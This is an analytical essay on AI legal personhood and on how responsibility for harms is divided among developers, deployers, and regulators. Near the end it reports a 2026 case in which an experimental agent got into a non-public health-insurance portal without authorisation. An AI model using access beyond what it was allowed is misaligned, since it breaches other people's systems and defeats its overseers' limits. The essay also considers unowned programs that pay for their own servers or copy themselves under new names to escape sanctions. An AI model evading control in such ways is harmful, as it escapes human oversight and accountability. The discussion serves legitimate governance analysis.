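Many lawyers who are open to legal personhood for AI have in mind a more limited status than one that would make a robot responsible for everything it does. Jacob Turner, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations and says that giving it to AI would not mean treating AI as human. A company, for instance, can own a house but can't marry or vote.

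The purpose of the bundle also matters. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2019) separates two questions that people often mix up. The first is whether AI systems have ultimate value and so deserve some of the protections that children have. The second is whether the law should hold them liable, for example when a security robot injures someone. A lawyer could favour liability for robots while thinking that they have no ultimate value.

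Another model comes from Roman law. A slave could run a business with a fund granted by his owner, called the *peculium*. The owner was liable for the slave's dealings only up to the value of the fund. Chesterman reports that Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo see an analogy with AI systems, which could trade in a similar way. Chesterman adds that the slave lacked legal personality, so the analogy suggests that a robot could have a dedicated fund without being a legal person. But as with the electronic person, if the owner put in too little, the pedestrian would not be fully compensated.

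AI systems can make contracts without being legal persons. Programs already trade shares and agree terms with one another, and Chesterman points out that American law recognises these contracts by treating the program as an extension of the person who uses it.

Pizzetti proposes a category between persons and things, which he calls "legal agentivity". It would recognise that an advanced system can act in legal transactions, but the system would remain a product and have no share in human dignity. Dignum could probably accept this if the people who make and use the product stayed liable for it. But it is unclear what the new label would then achieve.

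### AI systems that nobody owns

Dignum assumes that every AI system operates for some person or company. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, ask what should happen when one doesn't. They imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers. It keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then it harms someone. In other cases, the owner may hide behind shell companies, or the program may be open-source code written by contributors around the world who didn't know how anyone would use it.

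The paper, mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community assigns because doing so is useful. On this approach, nobody has to decide whether an AI program is conscious. The program could have some duties without most of the rights, which Leibo and colleagues call "sanctionability without suffrage". It would have to register before doing business, and a court could seize its money or cancel its registration.

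Their main precedent is the arrest of ships. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or unknown, so maritime law lets a court proceed against the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim.

But this precedent may show that personhood is unnecessary. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that such a procedure does not make the ship a person. It gives the court authority over property whose owners are absent. In 1828 the US Supreme Court heard a case called *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. If a court can take control of wine without making it a person, it could presumably do the same with a program's money and servers.

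Registration also has a practical problem, because someone who hides behind shell companies to avoid liability is unlikely to register the program. Leibo and colleagues suggest the companies that supply the underlying language models could refuse to serve unregistered programs. That might work, but those companies could instead refuse to serve any program without a named and insured owner, which would be simpler and would keep a person liable.

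They consider requiring an owner or guardian but reject this as insufficient, because owners die or disappear. But when somebody dies, their property normally passes to their heirs or to the state, and this should apply to a program as much as to a dangerous dog. Their argument is stronger when nobody can find an owner. Even then, as they acknowledge, a program that lost its registration might copy itself and start again under a new name.

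Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein gave a different reason for AI rights in 2024. As Leibo and colleagues summarise it, no penalty can deter an AI system without property because it has nothing to lose, but if it could own property, the threat of sanctions could deter it, as it deters people and companies. Sanctions would only deter a system that wants to keep its property. Dignum denies that current systems want anything, so she would say the argument does not apply to them. But it could apply to future systems, and neither of her replies addresses it, since she was discussing who is responsible for AI systems that work for people. The main drawback of letting AI systems own property is that having money also gives them more means to do harm.

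Alexander and colleagues also consider future systems. They distinguish legal persons that the law creates and can abolish, such as companies, from those it recognises because of what they are, such as human beings. They argue that, if some AI systems become very humanlike, treating them as objects will lead courts into contradictions, for example when people want to marry their robots or leave them money. Personhood of the second kind would be easier to justify if AI systems had moral standing. But even then the law might not have to make them persons, since it already punishes cruelty to animals without treating them as persons.

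### The law in December 2026

Legislators have so far agreed with Dignum. Alexander and colleagues found that AI systems are classed as objects wherever the law has settled their status. A few governments have made ceremonial gestures toward personhood. Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to the robot Sophia in 2017, and Albania appointed the AI system Diella as a minister in 2025. But Pizzetti notes that the Albanian prime minister keeps full legal and political responsibility for Diella.

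The European Parliament abandoned the idea of electronic persons in October 2020, when it told the Commission that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". According to Pizzetti, the EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems as products and gives them no legal status of their own.

The EU has found it harder to agree on who should pay. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by someone's carelessness with AI to prove their case. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so such claims still depend mainly on national law.

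The new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, is still in place. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. If the delivery robot reached the market after that date, the pedestrian can claim against its manufacturer without proving carelessness. She must still show that the robot was defective, but a court can presume this if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that a defect is likely. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people supply outside a business, so it does not resolve one of the cases that worry Leibo and colleagues.

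Some American states have gone further than the EU and banned AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. These bans don't settle who pays when an AI system injures someone.

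## If the machine is never responsible, who is?

Dignum holds nearly everyone involved with an AI system responsible. In her 2019 book, she calls for a "continuous chain of responsibility and trust" that includes the people who develop, manufacture, deploy and own AI systems. She extends it to governments that legislate, educators, organisations that scrutinise AI in their own fields, and members of the public, who should know their rights and duties.

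Holding everyone responsible is reasonable as a call to action, but someone harmed by a system needs a shorter list of responsible parties, because otherwise each party can blame the others. Dignum admits that distributing responsibility correctly is not simple, and she wants a more ambitious form of governance to monitor the chain. Her three ART principles give some idea of what that governance would check.

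### What the ART principles demand

In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum ties each principle to one feature of AI systems. Transparency concerns adaptation, so people should be able to find out how a system changes as it learns. Responsibility concerns the level of automation, or how much the system decides without a person. Accountability covers the results and the principles that guide how the system deals with others, especially people.

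She doesn't say which party has which of these duties, but they divide fairly naturally. Transparency falls mostly on developers and data providers, since they know what the system learned from. Responsibility falls on whoever chose to let the system decide alone. Accountability, the need to explain and justify decisions, falls on the organisation that applies the results to other people.

In the 2017 table, Dignum assigned some of these duties to the machine. By 2022 she rejects the idea that ethical AI gives machines a kind of responsibility and so relieves people of theirs. She thinks it gives people more responsibility, both for what the application does and for "their own decision of using AI" in that setting. She also resolves the ambiguity from her book's preface by assigning responsibility only to the "social component" of the socio-technical system.

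The responsibility for deciding to use AI is especially important because that decision is deliberate, even if the system's output surprises everyone. A bank, for example, chooses to use software to assess mortgage applications.

### A refused mortgage

Dignum mentions a refused mortgage as one of her examples, without giving details. Suppose a nurse applies for a mortgage, and the bank's AI system gives her a low score. She earns enough and has never missed a payment. But she has moved five times in six years to train at different hospitals, and the system has learned from old loans that people who move often are more likely to default. A bank employee sees the score and refuses her.

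Dignum's list of who might be responsible needs two changes to fit the nurse's case. Sensor manufacturers should be removed; they are probably on the list because she wrote it to cover parole decisions and medical diagnoses too. "The user" has to include both the managers who bought the system and the employee who accepted the score.

| Candidate | What they controlled | What they knew or could have found out |
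|---|---|---|
| Developer | the inputs, the learning method, the tests before sale | that the system used address history, and whether it misjudged people who move for work |
| Data provider | the address and payment records | whether the records were accurate, but perhaps not how the bank would use them |
| Bank managers | whether to use the system, the pass mark, whether anyone reviewed refusals | which kinds of applicants the system was refusing |
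| Bank employee | whether to accept the score, if the bank allowed exceptions | the nurse's payslips and her explanation, but not how the system reached the score |
| Legislator | whether lenders may automate such decisions, and what reasons they owe applicants | the general risks, but nothing about this applicant |

The managers should answer first, even though nobody in the table decided to refuse nurses in training. They chose to rely on the score, and they could easily have had someone check a sample of refusals. The developer should answer too if it sold the system for mortgages without testing it on people who move for work. If the developer built the system for small credit-card loans and the bank reused it for mortgages, more of the responsibility shifts to the bank. Coeckelbergh gives a similar example of face recognition software for medical use that is later used for police surveillance.

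An investigator would need records to assign responsibility in this way. In a 2022 keynote, Dignum described Design for Values, a method in which designers turn an abstract value into a concrete norm and then into a requirement that the software must meet. For the bank, the value might be fairness. The norm might be that applicants with the same income and payment record get the same answer, and the requirement might be a test that the software must pass. She also wants designers to document whose values they considered and who took part. The nurse's lawyer could then see whether the designers had overlooked people who move for work, or had thought of them and accepted the error.

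Without such records, the chain of responsibility can't be traced in practice. Coeckelbergh points out that many parties may have handled the software and data over many years, and that they often have an interest in misrepresenting their own part.

Even perfect records would show only who did what. To determine who failed, the investigator also needs to know what each party was supposed to do. A contract might, for example, require the developer to run the tests and the bank to audit refusals every quarter. The nurse also needs someone at the bank with the power to reverse the decision, because an explanation alone will not get her the mortgage. Dignum says a lot about documentation but much less about how to divide these duties.

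### The responsibility gap

The main objection to Dignum's chain is that it may lead back to people who did nothing wrong. Coeckelbergh sets out two traditional conditions for responsibility, which go back to Aristotle. Someone is responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew what she was doing. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and users of learning machines cannot control or predict the machines' behavior well enough to be justly held responsible for it, and that the machines cannot be responsible either. He called this a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He concluded that armies should not use such a weapon if nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime it committed.

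Dignum admits that AI systems are unpredictable and replies that this is why we need a chain of responsibility. But needing someone to be responsible doesn't make anyone responsible. The police may want a culprit for every death, but some deaths are accidents. In the 2022 keynote she also repeats her 2017 claim that owners or users fully control AI systems. If that were true, there would be no gap in responsibility, but the claim is hard to reconcile with her admission that the systems are unpredictable.

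She could give a better reply by focusing on the decision to use the system. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite, but he knows that it bites, and we blame him for letting it loose in a playground. Similarly, the bank didn't foresee that its system would turn down this nurse, but it knew that scoring systems make mistakes about unusual applicants. In many supposed responsibility gaps, someone is responsible after all, because they could foresee the kind of harm, if not the details.

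Some gaps in responsibility remain. Dignum notes in her 2019 book that traffic accidents kill 1.35 million people a year. She expects self-driving cars to cause some deaths too, but to reduce the total. Suppose a manufacturer tests its cars thoroughly and they prove far safer than human drivers, but one of the cars kills a cyclist because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. The manufacturer was right to sell the cars. It seems unfair to blame the engineers, and it is hard to think of anyone else to blame.

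### Answering for harm without deserving blame

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argued that in such cases too many people are responsible rather than too few. By "responsible" he means answerable. An answerable person can reasonably be asked to explain and justify what she did, and often owes that explanation to the people she harmed. On his view, someone is answerable for a harm, even if she is not at fault, if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

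Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear from him what happened and what care he took, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

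To explain why, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to do something and fail to do it, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting anyone, and now that he has hit someone, the next best thing includes answering for it.

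David Shoemaker, another philosopher, holds instead that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's judgement was fine. Kiener says that his own argument is not conclusive. But his view explains more easily than Shoemaker's why the driver would wrong the parents if he walked away without a word, when a bystander who did so would only be unkind.

Kiener then applies his view to AI. An engineer, Carol, designs a car to speed up when the road looks clear, and the software sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither choice alone would cause a crash, but together they do. Kiener concludes that both must answer for the crash, and so must any testers, regulators and consultants who contributed to it. Adding more people doesn't leave each with a smaller share of answerability,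 although those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer and may be the right people to ask first.

This is a good defence of Dignum's chain because it shows that the chain can be worth following even when it leads to people who are not at fault. In the cyclist's case, the engineers owe the family an account of how they tested the car. The defence also fits her preface, where she wrote that learning from failures matters more than assigning blame.

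But Kiener does not show that anyone deserves blame for the cyclist's death. If Matthias's gap is a gap in blame, it remains. Dignum can probably accept this, so long as she claims that people are always answerable for what AI systems do, not that someone is always at fault. The difference matters because "people are responsible" sounds like it means someone is always to blame.

Having many people to question may not help the nurse much either. She could receive sincere explanations from the developer, the data provider and three departments of the bank and still have nowhere to live. It may be more useful to replace the question of who is responsible with narrower ones: who owes her reasons, who must correct the decision, who should compensate her if she lost the house, and whether anyone acted badly. The bank might owe her reasons, a correction and compensation even if no one acted badly.

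One could go further and argue that the responsibility gap is an illusion. It seems to exist because we treat the system's output as an action and then look for someone responsible for it. If the system isn't an agent, as Dignum insists, the only actions are those of the people around it, and we can judge each of them separately. This argument seems mostly right, but it implies that her chain only identifies the people whose conduct we should examine and leaves open what each of them owes.

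### AI agents in 2026

Dignum has applied her view to the latest AI agents, such as programs that search the web to answer a question. In an essay on Thinking in Public on 12 September 2026, she argued that hacking and acquiring resources require computing power, energy, money and access rights, all of which people grant. She wrote that an agent does only what people or organisations have first made possible. She called the deployment of agents with broad permissions and no oversight "a governance failure, not an emergent property of the technology". She compared such an agent to King Midas's wish, which turned his food and family to gold because he set no limits on it.

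Her examples of real harm were the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office prosecutions. In each, officials or managers trusted software that wrongly flagged people for fraud or debt. These cases are easier for her than one where an agent finds its own way to a goal, because people could have checked the software's output and didn't.

Eleven days later, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave her critics one when he disclosed at the United Nations that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces much of the company's explanation. OpenAI had been training and evaluating an experimental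 model without the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model struggled to find the figures and got into a non-public part of the portal to look for them. OpenAI said that it had not authorised this and had found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

Dignum is wrong about access rights in this case. OpenAI gave the model computing power and an internet connection, but nobody gave it access to the non-public part of the portal. Because the portal had a weakness, Dignum could say that people made the breach possible, but only in the sense that householders with poor locks make burglaries possible, and we don't usually hold them responsible for those.

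She does much better on governance. OpenAI intended its models to use published statistics but didn't enforce that limit. Dignum's comparison with cars fits well, since we can build cars that reach 300 km/h and still enforce a limit of 30 outside a school. It was foreseeable that a model trained to hunt for information might look where it shouldn't, even if nobody could have predicted this portal. So the case doesn't seem to be a responsibility gap. Because OpenAI hadn't released the model, the case also shows that oversight has to begin before deployment.

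OpenAI notified the Australian government of the breach nearly three months after it happened. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

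OpenAI published an apology on 28 September. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) adds that he agreed the breach might never have come to light if the company had not reported it. His reason for waiting has some basis, since the first email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while the September statement said the model had retrieved some. But Kwon accepted that the company should have given partial information sooner, which seems right.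 Whoever is to blame for the breach, people at OpenAI decided when to report it, and the model's unpredictability does not excuse the four weeks between documenting the breach and sending the email.

An apology is also not a full answer. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it intended to "take accountability" in part by helping Australia develop ways to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. That work is useful, but it addresses future incidents. Accountability in Dignum's sense also requires the company to justify its past decisions, including letting a model without the usual safeguards use live websites.

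Australia may make such answers compulsory. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it did not release the review's findings. One recommendation is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, and another concerns options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence could suit Dignum's view well, since prosecutors could ask what the company did to prevent the harm without having to show that the machine had a guilty mind.

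In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) argue that engineers should build agents that can account for their conduct and demand accounts from others. They draw on research that divides accountability into three phases: one party reports what it did, the other questions it, and the other then judges it and may impose a sanction. An agent that expected to be held accountable in this way would have to decide in advance what information to keep. Cranefield and Oren also suggest that it would put more effort into the goals it had to answer for.

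Their proposal could shorten Dignum's chain. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only during a retrospective review of billions of runs, nearly eight weeks after it happened. If the agent had immediately reported reaching non-public files, the company could have acted that day. But an agent that ignores one limit might also give a false report, so someone would have to check its account against independent records.

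Cranefield and Oren deliberately leave aside accountability within the human organisations that develop and deploy AI, which concerns Dignum most. She could welcome their agents as a better source of evidence, but not as a substitute for accountable people. Someone at OpenAI would still have had to decide to tell Services Australia, however good the agent's report was.
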